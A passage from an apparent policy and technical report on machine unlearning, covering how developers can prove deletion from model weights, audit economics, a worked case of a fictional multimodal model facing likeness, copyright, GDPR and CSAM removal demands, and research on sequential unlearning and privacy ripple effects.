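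They conclude that unlearning is a property of the process, not of the resulting weights. A developer can therefore show only that it ran a suitable procedure, and someone outside the company has to verify that. Certified removal needs the same check, because its mathematical guarantee holds only if the developer ran the algorithm.

Later work suggests that the forgery is harder. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that a randomly chosen item can almost never stand in for a deleted one, so a forger has to engineer the substitute. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a checker can easily detect existing forgeries because the recomputed steps don't match closely enough. These findings are good reasons to trust a log that passes a strict replay, but the weights alone still aren't enough, because the checker also needs the log, the data and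 the software.

A model's weights can still disprove a deletion, even though they can't prove one. If the model readily recites Susan's ten-digit number, it is hard to imagine how an honest dataset without that number could have produced those weights.

### Verifiable unlearning

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes proposals to check the removal process by replaying the recorded steps, running the deletion inside secure hardware that protects its records from tampering, or producing a cryptographic proof.

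*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer convince a checker that a computation followed certain steps without revealing the data or the weights. The method adds a mask that switches off single items, whole classes or particular features during training. It also includes defences against forged batches.

The main obstacle is the extra computation that secure hardware and cryptographic proofs require. According to the survey, this is a significant challenge in practice, and training a large model is already expensive. Developers could get part of the benefit with little extra computation by giving a regulator a hash of the dataset and the training log when training ends. If anyone later rewrote the log to leave out Susan's sentence, the hash would no longer match the regulator's copy.

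Even a perfect proof covers only the items the developer listed, not copies the developer's search missed. The regulator must also check that the model in the proof is the one the public uses.

### How often should a regulator inspect?

Inspections cost money, and companies adjust to them. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game between an auditor and a company. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete, which the model expresses as ε. A larger ε means a sloppier deletion and a more accurate product. The auditor chooses the number of tests, m, and fines the company if any test fails. Leaving out a small correction, the chance of catching the company is

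1 − e^(−mε).

With ε = 0.1, one test catches it about 10% of the time, and ten tests catch it 63% of the time. With ε = 1, three tests are enough to catch it 95% of the time.

The main result is that an auditor may do best by inspecting less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough deletion costlier for the company, so it deletes less thoroughly, which is easier to detect. Suppose a fine brings in 20 times the cost of a test. The auditor's best choice is about seven tests at ε = 0.2 but only three at ε = 1, and the chance of detection still rises from 75% to 95%. Inspecting less is best only when fines and the number of requests are both high. Otherwise the auditor should inspect more.

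Lin and colleagues also find that announcing the number of inspections in advance always improves the auditor's overall result, as their model measures it. But if the auditor cares enough about income from fines after costs, it will announce fewer inspections, and the company will delete less.

Regulators shouldn't base their inspection schedules on this formula. It assumes the most powerful test theoretically possible and treats every test as independent, whereas real membership tests are weak and several tests of one model may repeat the same mistake. The experiments used a digit classifier with 7,850 weights. The paper compares its predictions with more frequent audits in some EU countries and less frequent ones in China, but many other things could explain that difference. A more reliable lesson is that audits need a test that can detect a poor deletion, because repeating a test that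 can't detect one doesn't help.

### Matching the evidence to the burden of proof

The strongest evidence of deletion is often unnecessary, because the law may put the burden on someone else or ask about something else.

| Who needs to show something | What they need to show | Useful evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose likeness someone has copied | A recognizable likeness | The output, the prompt and any uploaded photo | Proof that her photos were in the training data |
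| A copyright owner | Copying of protected expression | Matching outputs, extraction from the weights, or a planted number for the training copy | A membership test alone |
| A company answering an erasure request under the GDPR | Its own compliance | Records of the search and deletion, extraction tests on the weights, and an outside audit | A clean run of the public chatbot |
| A developer defending a CSAM safeguard | That the safeguard works, without producing the material | Data audits, harmless substitutes and authorized testers | Its own direct test, which may be a crime |

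Copyright owners rely on extraction because a claimant needs only one good example. A company under the GDPR has to document that personal data is absent, which is harder. A report of only "no leaks found" could describe 30 trials or 3 million, so the company should record what it searched for, what it found, which prompts it tried and how many, and the error rates of any membership test.

For CSAM, the developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, and it can start with the training data. If one entry in every 1.8 million is suspect, as in LAION-5B, an inspector would have to look at about 5.4 million random images for a 95% chance of finding one. Matching every file against the hotlines' fingerprints is therefore far more effective.

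The developer can then have others test each safeguard separately. A hotline that lawfully holds abuse images could run the developer's output classifier on them and report only the miss rate. If the UK authorizes testers under its new Act, they could turn the classifier off and measure how often the model produces such an image, stopping at the first one. Suppose the model produces none in 3,000 trials and the classifier catches all 300 images tested at the hotline. Then, with at least 90% confidence, the model produces an abuse image in at most 0.1% of attempts and the classifier misses at most 1% of such images, so at most one attempt in 100,000 would deliver one to a user. This assumes that the classifier works as well on the model's own images as on the hotline's, and that real users' prompts resemble the testers'.

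When no authorized tester is available, tests have to use harmless substitutes. These are better at revealing that a safeguard is weak than at confirming that it is strong.

### Tests that mislead under another law

A single test can miss some failed removals, though a developer with one mechanism for all four kinds of demand will be tempted to use just one. A test for word-for-word copying suits a newspaper's copyright claim, but the MUSE results showed that a model can pass it and still disclose private facts from the articles.

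A membership test has the opposite problem in a likeness case. Even if the test correctly shows that none of the teacher's photographs are in the training data, users can still upload one.

Three million clean outputs would be excellent evidence of meeting the EU code's commitment on outputs. A Munich court might take them to show only that the filter works, since the judges there looked for copies in the model's weights. A company that retrained its model without a song could still fail an output test if its chatbot found the lyrics on the web.

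Comparing an edited model with a retrained one can penalize a good safeguard, such as an edit that stops the model from drawing Mickey Mouse when the retrained model still would. Even a valid cryptographic proof that a developer had retrained without the confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B would not rule out the model making new illegal images by combining concepts it has learned (concept fusion).

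## Meeting four demands on one model: a worked case

Suppose a company in California runs Fresco, a model that writes text and draws pictures. People in the United States and Europe use it through a website, where they can upload photos and let it search the web. The company plans to publish the weights in six months. In a single week it learns of four problems:

- A film actor complains that people are using Fresco to put her in fake advertisements. She has licensed her face to one studio, which also uses Fresco.
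- A German songwriter finds that Fresco writes out the lyric of her best-known song.
- Marc, a nurse in Lyon, finds that Fresco gives strangers his home address.
- The company's software finds a picture in the training files whose fingerprint matches known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The company, the people and all the figures about Fresco are illustrative. The training files contain 40,000 photos of the actor, 300 copies of the lyric, two pages with Marc's address and one matched picture. Retraining from scratch takes four months and costs $20 million.

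| | Actor's likeness (California) | Lyric (Germany) | Marc's address (EU) | Matched picture (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Recognizable pictures she hasn't approved | The text in replies and in the weights | The address in the training files, the weights and replies | The file and its influence on the weights |
| Standard | Non-output | Non-output, plus non-memorization under the Munich rulings | Deletion from the files, non-memorization and non-output | Report and preserve the file, and stop training on it; no statute sets a standard for the weights |
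| Who must prove it | The actor must show an unauthorized use that harmed her | The songwriter must show copying, and the company any exception | The company must show that it complied | A prosecutor must show that the company knew |
| Exceptions | Consent, news, parody, transformative works | Licences, quotation, parody | Freedom of expression, legal claims and a few others | None that would let the company train on it |
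| Deadline | None fixed, though platforms have 48 hours for an intimate fake | Whatever the warning letter or court order sets | One month, or three for a complex request | Report "as soon as reasonably possible" |

### Trying each method alone

| | Weight editing alone | Filters alone | Retraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Fails for uploaded photos and the studio's licence | Works for most pictures but blocks some satire | Fails for uploaded photos and the studio's licence |
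| Lyric | May satisfy a rule on outputs, doubtful in Munich | Can satisfy a rule on outputs, fails in Munich | Works, but takes four months |
| Marc's address | Fails, because the files still contain it | Fails, because the files and perhaps the weights still contain it | Works for the files and weights, but misses the deadline |
| Matched picture | Fails to deal with the file | Fails to deal with the file | Ends its influence, but doesn't report it or prevent new illegal pictures |

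Within two days, engineers could edit the model to erase the actor's name and make the lyric and the address much less likely to appear in its output. But the studio would need its own unedited copy.

For Marc, the edit has practical flaws as well as a legal one. The two pages stay in the training files, so the next version of Fresco could learn his address again. The edited model might also stop completing "Marc lives at" but still name him when asked who lives in that building. The matched picture would stay in the files too, and nobody would report it.

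Filters suit the actor's demand best. The company can check prompts for her name, compare faces in uploads and outputs with hers, and exempt the studio's account. The filters would still block a satirist without a licence.

A text filter alone would not be enough to block the lyric, because Fresco could draw the words on a poster. The company would have to run text recognition on every picture and check the extracted text the same way it checks written replies. This would also catch Marc's address on a drawing of an envelope. The filter should block the address only in replies that also identify Marc, because the bakery on the ground floor of his building has the same address.

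Retraining does the most for the songwriter and Marc, provided the search finds every copy. But it takes a month longer than the law allows even for a complex request, and the old version would keep producing the address in the meantime unless the company took it offline. New requests would also keep arriving. If 500 people share one training run, each request costs $40,000, but anyone who writes in just after the run starts must wait for the next one.

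### A combined answer

A workable plan uses all three methods, each for the part it handles well:

1. On the first day, the company takes the matched picture out of the training files, locks it away and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It also checks that its classifier for new illegal pictures is running.
2. The same day, it turns on filters for the actor, the lyric, and Marc's name together with his address. The studio's account is exempt from the first.
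3. Over the next two weeks, it searches the training files for the lyric and the address, including scanned pages, and takes out what it finds.
4. It measures how probable the current weights make the lyric and the address. If either comes out, it edits the weights as a stopgap.
5. Within a month, it tells Marc what it found, what it has deleted and what the next version will change.
6. It trains that version without the lyric, the address or the matched picture. It keeps the actor's photos if it may lawfully use them, because the studio needs them.
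7. It tests the new version and leaves the filters on, since a web search could still turn up the lyric or the address.

Marc could object that a stopgap is not erasure. The company could reasonably reply that nobody can recover the address from the edited weights, but it would need test results to show this.

Much of the machinery can serve all four demands:

| Part | Shared? | For Fresco |
|---|---|---|
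| Intake | Yes | One form and case number, with a faster queue for intimate images |
| Data index | Yes | One search tool for passages, names and pictures |
| Filter software | Yes | One program that compares outputs with separate lists |
| Test tools | Yes, except for generating CSAM | The program that measures the lyric can also measure the address |
| Logs | Yes, with separate access | Dates, searches, changes and test results in one format |
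| Targets | No | A face, a text, a name with an address, and fingerprints from hotlines |
| Thresholds | No | Very low for CSAM, higher for lyrics and faces |
| Exceptions | No | The studio's licence, parody, journalism, or none |
| Reviewers | No | Lawyers for parody, privacy staff for Marc, specially trained staff for CSAM |
| Proof | No | Output tests for the actor, tests of the weights for the lyric and address, deletion records for Marc, and a report receipt for the picture |

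A shared index and shared logs create a legal risk, because an opponent in court can ask the company to search them. In July 2026 the *New York Times* and other news organizations asked a federal judge to penalize OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They rely partly on an employee's testimony (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI had a filter that detected and logged copied text. These claims are unproven, but Fresco's lawyers should assume that an index built to find Marc's address will also help the songwriter find her lyric.

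### What changes when the weights are public

The actor loses her best protection when people can download Fresco, because the face filter and the record of the studio's licence stay on the company's servers. But publishing a separate copy lets the company erase her from it without affecting the studio, which uses the hosted version. A determined user could still restore her face with a few photos and some further training, and she would then have to pursue whoever posts the fakes.

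The songwriter is better off in one respect, because her experts can download the weights and measure the lyric's probability themselves. If the weights still contain the lyric, each download could count as another copy. Marc's regulator would also have to consider what anyone with the weights could extract, which is a harder test for the company to pass.

The company should therefore publish only the retrained version. Training takes four months and the release is six months away, which leaves two months for testing. Publishing the edited version earlier would be risky, because nobody can recall the copies if the model starts producing the lyric or the address again.

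If someone finds another copy of Marc's address after the release and Fresco's developer must erase it, the GDPR also requires the developer to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the address, because the developer made it public. Requiring people to register before downloading Fresco would give the developer a contact list, but the developer couldn't make them install the new version.

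The risk of new abuse material is the strongest reason to withhold part of Fresco. People can remove the classifier and train the weights further on illegal pictures, and in the experiments described earlier, filtering children out of the training data gave open-weight models no lasting protection. The company could publish the part that writes text and keep the image generator on its servers.

### The case for sharing

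Suppose indexing Fresco's training files costs $2 million. If four teams each build an index, the company spends $8 million and gets four indexes that miss different things. A start-up could afford at most one. Without a shared index, it might check for CSAM, which carries criminal penalties, and do nothing about addresses until somebody complained.

A single index also helps catch material that one team might miss. A fan site might print the songwriter's lyric above her home address. Copyright staff working alone could remove the lyric and leave the address, but a shared case file would prompt someone to check the whole page. Complainants also need consistent treatment, so Marc should not get a slower or vaguer answer than a record company merely because a different department opened his letter.

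Hash-matching is the best precedent. Under the law set out in Counsel Stack's *Use to combat child pornography of technical elements*, NCMEC can give providers hashes of reported images, so even a small developer can use hashes that it could not lawfully have made. The method has also been useful beyond child abuse images. Since 2021 a British charity has run StopNCII, which lets adults compute the hash of an intimate picture on their own device. They send only the hash, and participating platforms use it to block uploads.

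### The case against sharing

The strictest cut-off can easily spread to the other demands. For CSAM, it makes sense to block a picture that has only a tiny chance of being illegal. If Fresco applied the same cut-off to the actor's face, it would also block pictures of a great many other women. Engineers rarely choose this deliberately, but it can happen when a program has only one score and one default, and its manager is thinking about the harm the worst mistake would do.

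A review process can be too strict for other uses as well. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. A process that gives so little weight to explanations would be useless for judging parody, because the defence depends entirely on the explanation.

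A single compliance report for all four demands can set the standard of proof too low, because the easiest evidence to include is a set of passed output tests. That may satisfy the actor, but Marc is entitled to more. A manager who sees all four demands marked as met may never ask whether anyone deleted the two pages.

The third worry is that a tool built for CSAM will end up blocking other things. This happened with Cleanfeed, which the British internet provider BT built to block websites that showed child abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court in London to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. Because BT already had the equipment, it could hardly argue that blocking was impractical.

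Defenders of the order can reply that a judge made it after hearing BT's objections, under a statute that allowed such orders. That is a better safeguard than an engineer's private decision, but building the system still made the order easier to get. Once Fresco can recognize one actor's face, a politician may ask a court to add another face.

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube extended hash-matching to terrorist images and videos by announcing a shared database of fingerprints. Footage of an attack may be propaganda on one page and news on another, whereas CSAM is illegal on both. The companies said a match would not lead to automatic removal, because each company would apply its own rules. They shared the fingerprints but kept the judgement separate, much as the combined answer does for Fresco.

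Apple met the same objection in August 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against fingerprints of known CSAM before users uploaded them to iCloud. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions. It dropped the plan in December 2022. The following year it gave a version of the critics' argument as a reason, so even Apple evidently found its promise not to extend the tool hard to rely on.

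A copyright filter used at scale can make millions of errors. YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of protected works, generated more than 700 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, but won about 60% of those disputes, or around 2.2 million. The low dispute rate isn't conclusive evidence that the matching is accurate, since many people with a good defence never dispute a claim, perhaps because they don't know they have one.

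The EU's 2019 copyright directive made large sharing platforms responsible for trying to keep out works that rightholders had identified. The Court of Justice upheld the rule in 2022 after Poland challenged it, but said that filters must be able to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. A CSAM fingerprint system does not need to make that distinction, because no quotation or parody exception applies to a known abuse image.

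On this evidence, sharing Fresco's software is defensible if each list has its own threshold, exceptions and reviewers. The small developer's argument is strong, since the realistic alternative is often no safeguard. But separate lists only limit errors and don't reduce the pressure to add a fifth list, so the company should require a legal basis and a named person's approval before anyone creates one.

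### Duties to keep and duties to delete

In its combined response, the company removes a picture, a lyric and an address from the training files, though it may also have to keep a copy of each.

The rule for the picture is the clearest. Under the federal statute in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a completed report to NCMEC counts as a request to preserve its contents. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to a year. A provider may keep the material longer to reduce online child exploitation, and must store it in line with a national cybersecurity framework. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the provider must also limit who has access to it.

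The Act also raised the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report. For a provider with fewer than 100 million monthly users, the maximum is $600,000 the first time and $850,000 after that. *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* (Counsel Stack) protects providers from most claims and charges that arise from reporting and preserving the material, unless they engage in misconduct.

The preservation duty also covers other files that are reasonably accessible and may give context. Fresco's staff should therefore keep the web address, the download date and perhaps other pictures from the same page. The locked store must have no connection to training, or the next version of Fresco could learn from the picture the company had reported.

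Chat logs are harder. Suppose the songwriter's American publisher sues in New York and wants Fresco's logs preserved, while Marc asks the company to delete a chat in which he typed his address. OpenAI faced this conflict in 2025. It normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user doing so, but on 13 May, in the *New York Times* lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep output it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025) points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and replies to paying business customers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Judge Wang wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

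That question was sensible because people who use a chatbot to get around a newspaper's paywall have a reason to delete the chat. But the order also covered millions of people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called it an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. The company stored the logs separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers whose data OpenAI never stored.

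OpenAI also argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's arguments and stressed that the company's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. That reasoning would not necessarily satisfy a European regulator. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims fits better, though the company would have to show that it needs Marc's chat for the case.

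The parties eventually agreed to narrow the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from having to save all newly deleted output after 26 September 2025. OpenAI would keep what it had already saved, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It would also continue saving output from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

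Other users got limited relief. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk when a protective order covered the logs.

Fresco's developer can prepare for such an order by recording which country each request comes from and by making it possible to keep one account's logs without keeping everyone's. It could then ask the court early for a sample or a list of relevant accounts. If it must keep Marc's chat, it should tell him so, say why, and delete the chat when the hold ends. The 300 copies of the lyric become evidence as soon as the songwriter threatens to sue, so the developer should remove them from the training files at once but keep them in a locked archive until the case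 is over.

### When one edit weakens another

So far, the company has had to edit Fresco only once. If it edits the model again every month, the edits can affect one another. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) describes how small losses of quality can accumulate, as they did in the MUSE tests, and how removing one target can weaken or reverse the removal of another. For example, suppressing next month's lyric might bring Marc's address back.

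*FIT to Forget* (2026) shows how fast the first problem can grow. A single removal with gradient ascent hardly affected a language model with 8 billion weights, but accuracy fell rapidly after 25 in succession. At one removal a month, Fresco would reach that number in about two years. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) found that negative preference optimization, a less crude method than gradient ascent, also got markedly worse over successive removals of larger groups of authors.

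This happens partly because requests resemble each other. When a second songwriter complains, the first edit has already made Fresco worse at handling song lyrics, so an equally strong second edit removes too much. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this cascading degradation. In its comparison, a chain of edits did more damage than separate edits that each started from the original model, even when the amount of forgetting was the same.

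Newer methods do better, at a price. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four successive removals of news articles:

| Method | Knowledge to keep, after removal 1 → 4 | Forgetting score, after removal 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization | 0.475 → 0.298 | 0.556 → 1.000 |
| SimNPO with an added term to separate the unwanted text | 0.423 → 0.410 | 0.839 → 0.604 |

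The first method's forgetting score rose overall across the four removals, but the model lost more than a third of the knowledge it was meant to keep. The second preserved the model, but its forgetting weakened. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method stayed close to a retrained model on the text to be forgotten through five rounds of 80 examples each, though the test used invented authors and was much smaller than years of real requests. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a model that handles both pictures and text, as Fresco does. Over five rounds, its method also lost knowledge the model was meant to keep, but more slowly than rival methods did.

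Waiting to handle several requests together reduces the number of edits. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests letting requests accumulate when the developer can't use the remaining training data, and *ICCU* (2026) assumes requests are handled in periodic rounds because updating a model for each one is impractical. Marc's one-month deadline limits how long Fresco's developer can wait. The developer can use a filter until the edit is made, but the filter alone doesn't complete the removal.

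It would be better for the company to go back each month to the last fully trained version and apply all the current edits together, rather than chaining them. With a new version every four months, no edit would have to last more than a few rounds. The drawback is that engineers would need Marc's address each time. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deals with image models under the opposite assumption, that the developer discards each item after handling the request. Discarding the data is better for privacy but makes it harder to check later whether an old removal still holds.

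### When deleting one person's data exposes another's

Retraining avoids these chains, but removing some training data can make the rest easier to identify. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 50,000 small pictures and measured how easily a membership test could identify each one. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained again. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test had originally identified 1.5% of the training pictures. After the removal it identified 0.6%, compared with the 0.1% expected if the remaining pictures had stayed as safe as before.

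The reason is that an unusual picture can stand out less when the training data include other unusual pictures. If the data include ten odd photographs of frogs, none stands out much, but removing the oddest nine makes the tenth an outlier. For the pictures that became most exposed, removing 25 well-chosen others produced more than half the effect of removing all 5,000. Removing 5,000 pictures at random made almost no difference.

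Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same layers in language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on it. Then they gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced from the text, and repeated the training. The retrained model produced addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion.

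Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain this, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer addresses in all five trials. The first model was already close to revealing the newly exposed addresses, since it predicted them unusually well. Unlike Carlini and colleagues, Borkar and colleagues also saw new addresses appear after deleting a random tenth of the total. The two teams measured different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

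Adding data can be worse. With one way of sampling the model's replies, a model trained on all the addresses revealed 283, while one trained on half of them revealed 57. Training on an address seems to make the model more likely to reveal others with the same first name. After training on one John's address, it can produce another John's that it had seen earlier but not revealed. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, the model revealed only 10 of the 177 addresses that had surfaced late in this way.

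Deleting two pages about Marc from Fresco's billions is unlikely to expose anyone. The experiments removed a large share of the most exposed items, or planted addresses densely in a small dataset. The danger is greater if thousands of people opt out at once, especially after a published attack has shown who is most at risk. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Checking that people request deletion only of their own data would make that much harder.

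The company should therefore test each new version for both the addresses it has removed and a sample of those still in the training files. The owners of the remaining addresses have never complained and may not know they have reason to.
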